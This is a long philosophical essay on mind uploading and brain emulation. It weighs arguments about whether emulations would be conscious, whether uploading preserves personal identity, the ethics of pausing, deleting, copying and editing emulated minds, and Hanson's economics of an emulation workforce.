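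Engineers could give an emulation a virtual body with a heartbeat to regulate. Seth would say that simulating a creature doesn't make it alive, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. But it isn't clear which feature of life consciousness is supposed to depend on. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If prediction and self-regulation produce experience, a machine might be capable of both. Experience might instead depend on metabolism itself, but Seth's evidence that many human feelings concern the body's condition doesn't show that a being without a metabolism couldn't feel anything.

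Brain activity is also tied to physical time, whereas a program gives the same result whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps. A functionalist would expect a conscious emulation that ran as slowly as the Fudan model to notice nothing odd, because everything inside it would slow down together. Seth sees the brain's dependence on time as one more reason to doubt that consciousness is computation.

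He also argues that people who want very detailed emulations contradict themselves, because the more biological detail a model needs, the less reason there is to believe that computation is all that matters. This does not follow, since engineers may need the details only because they affect which neurons fire and when. Similarly, an emulator of an old computer may need to model the electronics to get a video effect right, but the effect still appears on the screen.

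Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a talk given in Vienna in February 2026, argues that believers in uploading commit an "abstraction fallacy" by mistaking the map for the territory. Uploading is possible only if the mind is a pattern separable from its material. According to the essay, such patterns are abstractions from a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical events in the body, so copying the pattern would not produce a mind.

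A scan stored on a disk is a map, but a running emulation is more than that because its states cause one another, as a brain's states do. Whether this is enough for experience depends on whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, and calling uploading a fallacy assumes the answer. Another of the essay's objections is that nobody could test the computational view of mind, even in principle. But the view that consciousness needs a living body can't be tested either, since a perfect emulation would behave the same way whichever view was right.

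For a perfect emulation, the main positions give these verdicts:

| View | On ordinary chips | On chips with a circuit for each neuron and synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Conscious | Conscious |
| Searle | Not conscious just because it runs the program | Conscious only if the chips have the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Almost or entirely unconscious | Conscious, if the causal structure is close enough |
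| Seth | Probably not conscious | More plausible, but it may also have to be alive |

### What the emulation's own word is worth

Asking the emulation would not tell us whether it is conscious. If the original woman would say that she was conscious, an accurate emulation of her would say so too, whether or not it was. Its answer would be evidence only that the engineers had copied her speech correctly, so someone who thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of its being conscious should still think so afterwards. Chalmers similarly says that there is no point in doing the experiment on the patient with the switch in his head, because everyone knows that he will report no change.

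The emulation's report would be more informative if consciousness did something in the brain that no computer could do, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes. An unconscious emulation would then go wrong somewhere, perhaps when it tried to describe a new feeling. If the emulation talked about its feelings for years as naturally as the original woman had, that would be evidence against Penrose's view. That evidence would not help to decide between Chalmers's view and integrated information theory, because both allow an unconscious system to talk like a conscious one.

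Some people still give more weight to an emulation's report that it is conscious than to a language model's. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, a language model he was working on, was conscious. Seth thinks people attribute consciousness to such models because of the language, and points out that nobody seems to have claimed it for AlphaFold, which is built similarly but predicts the shapes of proteins.

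An emulation and a language model could both say fluently that they are conscious. The emulation would say so through a copy of the process that led the original person to speak, so if functionalism is true, its claim is as reliable as that person's was. A language model learned its words from other people's descriptions of their feelings, so its claim could be false even if functionalism is true. Anyone who thinks that nothing on an ordinary computer can be conscious will give no weight to either claim.

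Most people may judge whether a digitised mind is conscious by impression rather than argument. Chalmers expects nearly everyone to be convinced that such minds are conscious once they see friends and relatives behave normally with partly replaced brains. Seth compares the impression that a machine is conscious to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. If both are right, society will come to treat digitised minds as conscious whether or not they are.

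### A rich future with nobody in it

Digitised minds could bring about a Singularity even if they were not conscious, because the argument for one depends only on what they can do. Seth also distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. He regards intelligence as a matter of doing, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence, though he allows that some kinds might depend on biology in ways no simulation could capture.

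Whether digitising minds was worthwhile would depend on whether the digitised minds were conscious. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an extremely wealthy and technologically advanced future society in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Digitising minds could produce such a society without anyone intending it. People might upload one after another, reassured by cheerful reports from earlier uploads. If uploads were unconscious, those reports would be false but would still sound convincing.

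Competition could have the same effect even if some digitised minds were conscious. If integrated information theory is right, a conscious emulation needs special hardware, and an employer who moved it to cheaper ordinary chips would get the same work from it without the consciousness. Consciousness could also be lost if functionalism is right, because a company might save money by replacing an emulation with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network would not share the emulation's organisation, so Chalmers's principle would not imply that it felt anything. Customers would see no difference in the work, so the company would have no commercial reason to find out whether the network was conscious.

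Bostrom's empty future also requires conscious people to disappear. If biological people survived and kept a share of the wealth, they could enjoy what unconscious copies produced, much as they enjoy what other machines produce. The danger is greatest if people replace themselves with copies, or if the copies' economy leaves biological people with nothing to live on.

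## Whether the digitised mind would be the person who was scanned

If an emulation of a woman's brain is conscious, someone will wake up with her memories and be glad that the procedure worked, but may not be her. "The same" can mean exactly similar, as two coins from one mould are, or it can mean one and the same, as a woman of sixty is the same person as the girl she was at six, though very unlike her. Engineers who build an emulation aim for exact similarity, but a person who hopes to survive as one needs it to be one and the same person as her.

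Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So even if his principle that the same organisation produces the same experiences is true, it doesn't follow that an emulation would be the original person. Even if an accurate emulation would be conscious, whether the person scanned survives may still depend on how the engineers make the copy.

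### When the scan leaves the original alive

In Chalmers's first case, a scanner records the brain of a man called Dave without harming it, which no existing technology can do, and a computer runs an emulation based on the scan. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Both remember lying down in the scanner, but it is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends.

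Schneider and Mandik's *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future* describes a similar case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour and uploads his mind to avoid dying of it. The machine copies his brain perfectly, but he wakes up on the operating table, astonished to find himself still in his own body.

Chalmers turns the case into an argument for pessimism about destructive uploading:

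1. If the scan leaves the original alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original either.
3. So if the scan destroys the original, DigiDave is not Dave.

Both logic and intuition support the first premise. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave has. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, even though one might be asleep while the other was awake. The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is exactly the same in both cases, and what happens to a body in another room doesn't seem to change who he is.

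Closest-continuer theorists reject the second premise. They think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave did not exist. But suppose the scan leaves Dave unharmed and the technicians kill him an hour later. BioDave is the closest continuer for that hour, so Dave dies when they kill him. If they had killed him during the scan, he would have survived as DigiDave. It is hard to believe that Dave could fail to survive because they waited an hour to kill him.

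### When the surgeon replaces the brain part by part

Chalmers's argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement. He imagines a surgeon who replaces 1% of the brain of a man called Dave each month with a circuit that does the same job. After 100 months, no brain tissue is left.

1. Each month, the person after the replacement is the same person as before it.
2. If that is true of every month, the person after 100 months is Dave.
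3. So the person after 100 months is Dave.

The second premise follows from the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that one particular replacement ended Dave's life. The surgeon could divide that replacement into smaller ones, down to single neurons, and the objector would then have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a man. If so, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without their knowledge. The objector could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years anyway, so everyone might be dying in the same way.

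His second argument applies if Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness, so it continues through all the replacements as a single stream, and a single stream of consciousness belongs to the same person from beginning to end.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive replacement over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, and then over minutes or seconds. At the limit, the surgeon replaces the whole brain at once, which amounts to destructive uploading. This gives the final argument:

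1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant destructive uploading.
3. So he survives instant destructive uploading.

### Where the two arguments collide

A person could consistently believe that a harmless scan would leave her in her own body and that gradually replacing her brain would move her into the machine. But she cannot consistently extend both beliefs to a scan that destroys the brain, because the first would then imply that she dies and the second that she survives. Either at least one of the beliefs is false, or at least one does not extend to that case.

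Chalmers thinks the pessimist should say that the intermediate stages matter. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one, it is natural to say the same ship remains, whereas an exact duplicate built from new timber is another ship. In gradual uploading, each new circuit joins a brain that is already working as Dave's. In destructive uploading, only data connects the old brain to the new one. This reply would be stronger if pessimists could say how long the intermediate stages have to last. If a month is long enough and a thousandth of a second is not, the change from survival to death has to come at some duration in between.

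He thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the harmless scan as a case of fission, in which one person divides into two and survives in some sense as both. He instinctively leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He considers gradual uploading the safest kind and is reasonably confident that people could survive it.

Even a safe gradual procedure would leave Dave in only one machine, whereas the route to a Singularity depends on making many copies. If Dave's engineers copied him onto a second machine and left the first one running, the Dave on the first machine would be in BioDave's position. If they erased the first machine, the procedure would again be destructive uploading. Moving him gradually each time would avoid the problem but produce no extra workers.

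### What a person has to keep in order to survive

The disagreement is partly about what makes someone the same person over time. Biological theorists say that a person survives only if her brain or living body does. Psychological theorists say that she survives if her later mental states, such as memories and intentions, develop from her earlier ones in the right way. The philosopher Eric Olson explains how the psychological view could allow a person to survive uploading. The emulation's mental properties would resemble yours and be caused by them, much as your present ones resemble and were caused by yesterday's. If that is all survival takes, the person in the computer would be you.

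*From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025) describes a choice on which the two views conflict. A patient is dying after a car crash. Her doctors can scan her brain and run the emulation on a supercomputer that controls a new body, or try a dangerous operation to transplant her brain into such a body. Someone who thinks she is her brain should choose the transplant, however dangerous it is. Someone who holds the psychological view should choose whichever procedure is more likely to work.

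The psychological view has trouble with the harmless scan, because BioDave and DigiDave both continue Dave's mental life. Michael Cerullo answers that Dave continues in both, a view he calls psychological branching identity. A defence of this view published by Carboncopies challenges the assumption that Dave's stream of consciousness must stay with his old brain while an unrelated stream begins in the upload.

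A defender of branching identity has to explain how two people with different experiences can both be Dave without being each other. One way is to treat a person as something like a novel. In Mandik's comparison, a publisher who prints thousands of copies of a novel has still published only one story. *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, by Jonah Goldwater, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in the way a story is. Goldwater considers Chalmers's defence of uploading unsound because Chalmers does not treat minds as abstract.

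Schneider replies that abstract things don't change or cause anything, whereas minds do both. She thinks a mind is at best one running instance of a program, which is a physical object. If she is right, DigiDave is a second instance. A person's death also differs from the burning of one copy of a novel. The story survives in other copies, but BioDave would lose all his future experiences even if DigiDave went on to have plenty of his own.

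The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about identity. He considered a patient whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into two different bodies, both successfully. If only one transplant had worked, we would say that she had survived. She can't be the same person as both recipients, because they are different people, but the success of the second transplant doesn't weaken her relation to the first recipient. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, which can hold between one person and two successors. On this view Dave has no reason to fear destructive uploading as he would fear death, even if DigiDave is not strictly Dave.

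Parfit's view avoids the contradictions, but it is hard to accept in practice. Suppose that an hour after a successful scan, a nurse tells BioDave she is about to kill him painlessly. If relation R is all that matters, he is losing only about an hour of memories, since DigiDave has the rest. Most people in his position would feel they were losing more than that. Parfit could say their fear is mistaken, but they could take it as evidence against his theory.

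Schneider and Mandik also give three reasons to think Jake's upload is only a copy of him. Ordinary objects move along a continuous path, but Jake's brain stays where it is while his mind is supposed to jump into a computer. Engineers could download the file into several bodies at once, and at most one of them could be Jake. Finally, Jake survived the scan, so there is no reason to think he is anyone else.

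The last two reasons depend on cases with more than one candidate, so they don't settle what happens when there is only one. The first reason applies to destructive uploading, but it may not apply to gradual replacement if the surgeon puts each circuit where the old tissue was, because Dave's brain then never leaves his skull. Psychological theorists would add that minds don't have to move the way coffee cups do.

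*Intelligence Unbound* (2014), edited by Blackford and Broderick, includes a reply to Chalmers by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. According to Blackford's introduction, Pigliucci denies that a machine could think or be conscious merely by processing information as a digital computer does. If he is right, the emulation would not be conscious, and we would not need to ask who it is. His objection no longer applies if we assume that the emulation is conscious.

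| View | Scan leaves the original alive | Scan destroys the original | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological continuity | She stays in her body | She dies | She dies, perhaps at no exact moment |
| Closest continuer | She stays in her body | She survives | She survives |
| Branching identity | She continues as both | She survives | She survives |
| Parfit | Both have what matters | What matters continues | What matters continues |
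| Schneider | She stays in her body | Probably only a copy remains | Doubtful |

### How philosophers voted

Professional philosophers are divided. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 of them by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. It asked whether a person would survive a teletransporter, which destroys her and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, and 31% that she dies. The rest were unsure, did not know the issue or rejected the choice.

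| View of personal identity | Share of philosophers | Traveller survives | Traveller dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact, such as having the same soul | 12% | 33% | 47% |

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 people, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", was survival or death. The wording does not separate sudden from gradual replacement, and a philosopher could answer "death" because she thought the emulation would be unconscious. The teletransporter question is a better test of views about identity, because hardly anyone doubts that a flesh-and-blood duplicate would be conscious. Chalmers expects biological theorists to be even more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation.

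### Agar's wager

A person offered a destructive scan would have to decide without knowing which view is right. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that she should refuse unless she is certain. He calls this Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent. If Kurzweil is right that computers can think, uploading gives her a longer life and a better mind. If Searle is right that they can't, she dies and an unconscious machine replaces her. If she refuses, she lives either way. Agar's wager is about consciousness, but it applies equally to the risk that a conscious upload would be someone else.

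Agar says that even someone who is 80% sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse, but he puts no figures on what she would gain or lose. Let p be the probability that she survives. Uploading is worth the risk if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

so p has to be greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). For illustration, suppose that life as an upload would be worth 1,200 good years to her. The gain is then 1,200 minus the good years she would have had anyway, and the loss is those years.

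| Her situation | Loss if uploading kills her | Gain if it preserves her | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with medicine that offers 1,000 more years | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| Aged 40, with today's medicine | 40 | 1,160 | 3.3% |
| Aged 85 | 6 | 1,194 | 0.5% |
| Six months to live | 0.5 | 1,199.5 | 0.04% |

Agar has the first woman in mind, because he expects medicine to defeat ageing before anyone can upload, so candidates will have a great deal to lose. At 80%, uploading would be rational for her only if it offered a life worth more than 1.25 times the one she gave up. Agar doubts that it would, because she could have good health and a sharper mind without uploading, and people have few desires that only an enormous intellect could satisfy. Uploading might even make things worse by her present standards if her enhanced self stopped caring about her children.

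If medicine makes slower progress than Agar expects, uploading looks much better. He accepts that it could be rational for people with a terminal illness. Scanning the preserved brain of someone who has just died would not shorten her life, so her only reasons to refuse would be expense and fear of what might happen to the copy.

The table probably makes uploading look too attractive to the 40-year-old woman. Few people would give up 40 certain years for a 3.3% chance of 1,200 years. Agar similarly observes that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. If she valued life as an upload at only twice her remaining years, she would need a 50% chance of getting it.

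She could also put off the scan until the end of her life, keeping her 40 years and still having a chance of the 1,200. On the table's figures, waiting is the better choice unless it lowers her chance of surviving the upload by more than 3.3 percentage points. It might, because dementia could destroy what the scan was supposed to copy. Broderick suggests that an earlier scan might be more reliable for this reason.

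In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy replies that a rule against doing anything that might entail death is useless, because too many actions carry that risk. He also thinks the probability of death is lower than Agar recognises. The first reply is effective against Agar's claim that anything short of certainty makes uploading irrational. It is weaker against his example of a 20% chance of death, which is far greater than the risks people take every day.

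Doubts about identity make uploading riskier. If a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that the upload would be conscious and a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be her, her chance of surviving is 40%. Some outcomes could be worse than death. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* repeats a warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. The same commenter thinks it is confused to assign a probability to whether you would "really go on". Parfit's followers might agree, because they think that once we know how the upload continues your mental life, we know everything that matters.

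Refusing to be digitised also carries a risk, because the person may die when they could have survived. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* imagines grandchildren in 2110 who conclude that their grandparents died because they could not accept that people are physical machines.

### Volunteers, killing and replacement

The Singularity does not require the digitised mind to be the person who was scanned, but beliefs about identity would affect who agreed to a scan. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. People interested in having their bodies frozen are not typical, but the first project might need only one suitable volunteer.

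Surveys of the public have measured moral approval of uploading, not willingness to do it. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a LessWrong post, describes four studies with 952 participants. People who were anxious about death or keen on science fiction were more likely to approve. Older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, although they have the most reason to try it under Agar's wager. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found more approval among people who did not believe in an afterlife than among those certain of one.

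Mandik calls a person "metaphysically daring" if she is willing to bet that she would survive the move to silicon. Daring people would make more copies of themselves than cautious people, and he argues that this could make them fitter in the Darwinian sense. Even if the difference in attitude were small at first, after a few rounds of copying most digitised minds might think that uploading was survival simply because their originals did. Their agreement would not be evidence that they were right, just as an emulation's claim to be conscious would not be evidence that it was.

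If the digitised mind is the person who was scanned, a destructive scan is a drastic operation from which the patient recovers. Otherwise the surgeon kills her with her consent, which is closer to assisted suicide than to treatment. A project could avoid this problem by scanning only people who had already died, but it would have fewer candidates, and some of their brains would be damaged.

Whether people survive uploading also affects whether humanity would take part in the Singularity or be replaced. Chalmers thinks people will probably have to leave their biological brains behind to match the speed and capacity of machines. If they survive uploading, some people alive when the Singularity begins could take part in it. If they don't, uploading everyone would mean that everyone had died, leaving successors who remember being human. Broderick expects people who believe in uploading to buy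 it as soon as it is available, without waiting for philosophers to agree. Humanity would then divide into people in their original bodies and "copies of dead humans".

A person who survived being uploaded might not survive later improvements, because a superintelligent mind might share almost nothing with the person it came from. Chalmers thinks someone could survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, but a project competing with others would have little reason to go that slowly.

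## How digitised minds should be treated, and what an economy of copies would be like

If a digitised mind can suffer, it has moral status, whoever it turns out to be, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. Its treatment could become a problem long before anyone made a good copy, because the first emulations are likely to be damaged. One might be in pain or permanently confused, and its makers might mistake its distress for a software fault. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by Gizmodo, compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities. They would experience their own defects and have no representative on any ethics committee.

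### Research on animals and on flawed minds

The first emulations will probably be of animals. Sandberg expects researchers to start with species whose nervous systems are well understood, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move on to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed that experimenters should assume an emulation could have any mental property the original has and "treat it correspondingly" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Under this principle, someone who would give a mouse painkillers before an operation should give an emulated mouse virtual ones.

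The principle applies whether or not emulations are conscious. In his 2015 blog post *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg argues that because nobody understands consciousness, researchers should avoid doing things they might come to regret. He suspects that they call their models "just a simulation" partly because it saves work and avoids arguments at meetings, and that once they have decided a system doesn't matter, they will be reluctant to change their minds. He even worried about CyberChild, a virtual infant with only 21 neurons in each region of its brain, because the regions formed a fairly complex network.

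The philosopher Jonathan Birch also takes emulated animals seriously. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he imagines that OpenWorm, a project to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, succeeds and leads to an OpenFly and an OpenMouse. A living mouse is sentient, meaning it has experiences that feel good or bad, so an emulation that carried out all the same computations might be sentient too. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls for precautions in proportion to the risk whenever there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, even without proof, and he told 80,000 Hours that he is keen on citizens' assemblies. His approach leaves more room than Sandberg's for treating an emulated mouse differently from a live one, since the case for the emulation's sentience is weaker.

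Critics could object that Sandberg's principle overprotects software. If emulations feel nothing, following it would slow research that might spare millions of real animals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an emulated mouse feels pain as a real one does. Replacing one live mouse with one emulation would cut the expected suffering by 90%, and a rule that treated the two alike would give researchers no reason to switch. But emulations are easy to copy, and running a hundred of them would cause ten times the expected suffering of using the one live mouse.

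The principle is therefore most convincing where precautions cost little. Virtual painkillers would cost almost nothing and, unlike real ones, need not have side effects. A ban on ever deleting an emulated mouse would be expensive and hard to justify, since laboratories routinely kill real mice. The principle could also protect too little, because it copies the standard that already applies to the animal. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the main American animal welfare law excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

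The same principle becomes very demanding when applied to human emulations. Doctors may not kill a patient because she is severely ill and expensive to look after. Sandberg thought that if an emulation had the same condition, its makers could not switch it off either. They might end up with many emulated "patients" who used a lot of computing power, taught them nothing new and had no realistic hope of a cure.

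The makers could pause the patients, who would experience nothing while stored and could be repaired if engineers later found the fault. But the makers might have to store thousands of such people, and no one would be obliged to find the cure. Many would come from routine engineering, in which a team tries different versions of a model and discards the worse ones. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems.

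Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes how much suffering this could involve. In their thought experiment, a company combines the scans of thousands of volunteers into an emulation called Emma. She starts out incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind works roughly like that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and it takes another million or so before she can think clearly. No current computer could run a human emulation nearly fast enough for this, and engineers who copied one person's brain would start much closer to a working mind. But even a thousandth of Emma's development time could mean thousands of years of psychosis.

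### Pausing, deleting, resetting and editing

Ordinary morality assumes that people die once and cannot be restored. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it permanently ends both a person's experience and her identity. For emulations, some of these harms can occur without the others.

Pausing an emulation could do serious harm, even though it seems the mildest thing an operator could do. A woman paused for ten years would lose none of her own lifespan and would feel that no time had passed, but her children would be ten years older and her friends might have died. If nobody ever restarted her, the result for her would be much the same as death, although no one would have destroyed anything. BioEdge asks whether emulations could therefore claim a right to run from time to time. Running an emulation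 very slowly raises a similar problem, because someone running at a hundredth of normal speed could hardly hold a conversation with her family.

Deleting a digitised woman is as bad as death if no other copy of her exists. If the operators have a backup from the night before, she loses a day, which Sandberg calls a partial death. Cases in between are harder, such as when the only other copy separated from her a year ago and has since moved to another city and married. Her childhood memories survive in that copy, but her memories of the past year are lost, and the other copy has no reason to take up her friendships. A backup also does little for her if its owner never intends to run it.

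Resetting a digitised worker every evening would look much like deleting her and restoring a backup. Suppose an employer restores the same rested version of a woman each morning for 20 years, or about 5,000 working days. That amounts to 5,000 deaths if a reset is death, or 5,000 lost days if it is only forgetting. Even if it is only forgetting, she can't learn from any of those days, make a friend at work or notice that her life isn't going anywhere. Emma's makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good holiday, so they repeatedly start her in that state. She enjoys each morning, but the holiday she remembers happened years ago or never happened.

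A copy that runs for an hour and then ends is in a different position, because the original carries on. Shulman's comparison with forgetting an evening fits if nothing important happened in that hour, but less well if the copy solved a problem she had worked on for years or decided halfway through that she wanted to live. The shorter the copy's life, the fewer memories and desires she has that the original lacks, but she can still be frightened.

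The company that made Emma might say that it deleted dangerous versions of her in self-defence. Bradley and Saad answer that many of these versions were too confused to threaten anyone when they were deleted, and that the company had created the danger itself. They think its best defence is that the other things it did to Emma made her life not worth continuing, but the company would have to admit to those things to use it.

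Editing motives is the hardest practice to judge because it can remove both a grievance and the complaint about it. If engineers adjusted a digitised woman until she loved unpaid accounting, she would sincerely say she was happy to do it. Bradley and Saad compare this to brainwashing, and argue that her later agreement does not justify the work because it came from the treatment she is supposed to be agreeing to. An opponent could reply that nobody chooses their own motives, since parents and schools shape children too. But decent parents do this largely for the child's sake and expect the child to argue back, whereas the engineers test each change and keep adjusting the woman until she stops objecting.

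An employer could get the same workforce without editing anyone's mind. It could scan a thousand people, find one who already loved accounting and didn't mind being reset, and copy only her. Her consent would be as real as anyone's. The arrangement is still troubling because the employer chose her for not objecting, so its workers' satisfaction would be very weak evidence that it treated them well.

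### Whether identical copies count separately

If 5,000 copies of one woman suffer in exactly the same way, the harm might be 5,000 times as great as if one copy suffered, or it might be no greater. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) studies this question using good lives. In its thought experiment, Alice, Bob and some other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. Doctors can scan them, and computers can then run the rest of their lives in rich virtual worlds. The computers are sealed off from each other and from everyone outside, so the only reason to run these lives is that they are good in themselves. Someone has to choose between running *N* different people's lives once each and running Alice's life *N* times, identical in every detail.

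If each life has value V, both choices are worth N × V, and repeating Alice is probably cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept and describes two alternatives. Under "replication inferiority", repeating Alice's life adds less value than running a different person's, and under "replication futility", it adds none. He doesn't think it matters whether the repetitions happen at the same time or one after another.

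The usual reason for valuing each additional item less does not apply here. People get tired of oranges, so they value the eleventh less than the first, but no Alice has met another Alice or remembers living before. Kent suggests that fairness may explain part of the intuition, since it seems wrong to give one person *N* lives when *N* people could each have one. He would also be pleased by the promise of an extra year of life, but the promise that other computers would repeat that year exactly would add little.

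The best argument for futility concerns what counts as one copy. Suppose an engineer splits every wire in the computer running Alice's mind lengthways, so that two identical circuits run side by side. If copies count separately, the engineer may have doubled the value of her life, but if only the pattern of computation matters, it seems more natural to say that there is still one life.

The argument is much less attractive when the life is bad. Futility would imply that someone who had already tortured one emulation could run a million exact repetitions and do no further harm. It would also imply that the suffering of the hundred emulated mice was no worse than that of one, if they were identical. People who find that monstrous should probably reject futility for good lives as well, unless they can explain why repetition matters for pain but not for pleasure.

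Kent extends his argument to copies that differ slightly. If two lives differ only in that a patch of colour looks briefly darker in one, it would be odd for the second life to have full value when an exact repetition would have none. A copy's value should therefore rise gradually as it differs more from the original. Kent wants to settle how to value copies before anyone builds an AI to maximise the number of good lives, because such a system might find the life that needed the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere.

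His argument does little to justify employers deleting workers. Two copies of an engineer working on different problems will have different experiences within minutes, and one can be in pain while the other is not. The copies share a past, but so do twins to some extent, and people don't generally think that killing one twin matters less because the other is alive.

### Consent, ownership and theft

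A volunteer for the first scan could not know what she was agreeing to. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare her with the early astronauts and the people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project. They recommend a long period of training, partly to give her time to change her mind, and would exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressured to volunteer. DNA donors could not withdraw their data once it was public, and Feygin and colleagues ask whether a person could withdraw her scan once the emulation was living as a separate individual.

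A volunteer could reasonably ask the project to destroy the file of her scan before anyone ran it. Once it had been run, withdrawing the scan would mean killing someone who might want to live. The volunteer would have no more right to decide this than a mother has to decide whether her adult daughter lives.

Suppose instead that the volunteer agrees in advance that each of her copies will work for an hour and then end. That agreement doesn't settle the matter. If a copy is the same person as the volunteer, she should be able to change her mind, as participants in medical research can, and if she is someone else, the volunteer had no right to consent for her. The agreement is still some evidence of what the copy wants, because just after waking she will have nearly the same opinions as the volunteer. But the operators would have to ask her at the end of the hour whether she agrees to end,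 and accept a refusal.

Refusals could be expensive. If computing cost $5 an hour, running a copy for another 50 years would cost about $2.2 million. If only one copy in a hundred refused, that would still add $22,000 to the average cost of an hour's work. An employer would have a strong reason to pick people who never refused, to edit those who did, or not to ask.

A scan of someone's mind would be more private than any file that exists today. Whoever held it could run a copy, question her about her passwords, delete her, and try a different approach on a new copy until one revealed them. The original person might never find out, because copying the scan would leave it in place. If the police found a stolen copy, they could not simply delete her, because she would be a victim and probably the best witness.

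Sandberg suggests strict privacy laws and giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski replies that the officials who enforced these laws would be no more trustworthy than the owners. He wants emulations to be able to leave. They would earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or move to whichever country offered the best terms for their taxes. An emulated dog could do neither, so he suggests letting people sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages.

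### Voting when voters can be copied

Bradley and Saad argue that Emma has much the same interest in politics as any adult, so it would wrong her to deny her a say. The same reasoning would give each of her copies a vote, which would let people buy elections. Suppose a million voters are evenly divided, and one of them makes 100,000 copies of herself on election day and runs each for an hour to vote. If each copy costs $5 an hour to run, her side wins for $500,000, and she can delete the copies afterwards.

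A waiting period of several years would stop this trick, unless a party planned ahead and made its copies early. Another rule could give each original person one vote, to be shared among her copies. That would protect elections, but a thousand copies who had lived apart for 30 years, with different jobs and opinions, would each have a thousandth of a vote. The state could instead limit copying and give every copy a full vote, but it would then have to control who could reproduce and how often. No rule can allow unlimited copying, give every copy an equal vote and also stop people from manufacturing a majority.

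Limiting the number of copies seems the least bad of these options for a democracy that wants to treat emulations as citizens. It would also make the economy different from the one in the most detailed account of a society of emulations, which depends on unrestricted copying.

### Hanson's account of wages

Hanson gives this account in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is an emulation. He expects wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of running a copy. Suppose an hour's work is worth $50 and an hour of computing for one emulation costs $5. A new copy earns $45 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will make one. In the textbook model described earlier, the wage falls in proportion to the cube root of the number of workers if the stock of machines stays the same:

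| Workers, compared with the start | Hourly wage | Wage minus running cost | Total output, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $45 | 1 |
| 8 | $25 | $20 | 4 |
| 125 | $10 | $5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | $5 | $0 | 100 |

In the last row, copying is no longer profitable because each worker earns only what a copy costs to run, even though society produces a hundred times as much as before. A biological person who needed $15 an hour for food and rent could no longer live on her wages once the workforce had grown about 37-fold. More machines would raise wages for a time, but as long as a copy earned more than it cost, someone would profit by making another.

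Competition would also decide who was copied. Suppose one woman gets 20% more done in an hour than a typical worker and costs the same to run. Employers would keep copying her until her wage fell to $5 an hour. A typical worker would then earn about $4.17, too little to pay for the computer they ran on. Small differences in ability could therefore lead to enormous differences in how often people were copied, and Hanson expects the great majority of emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people.

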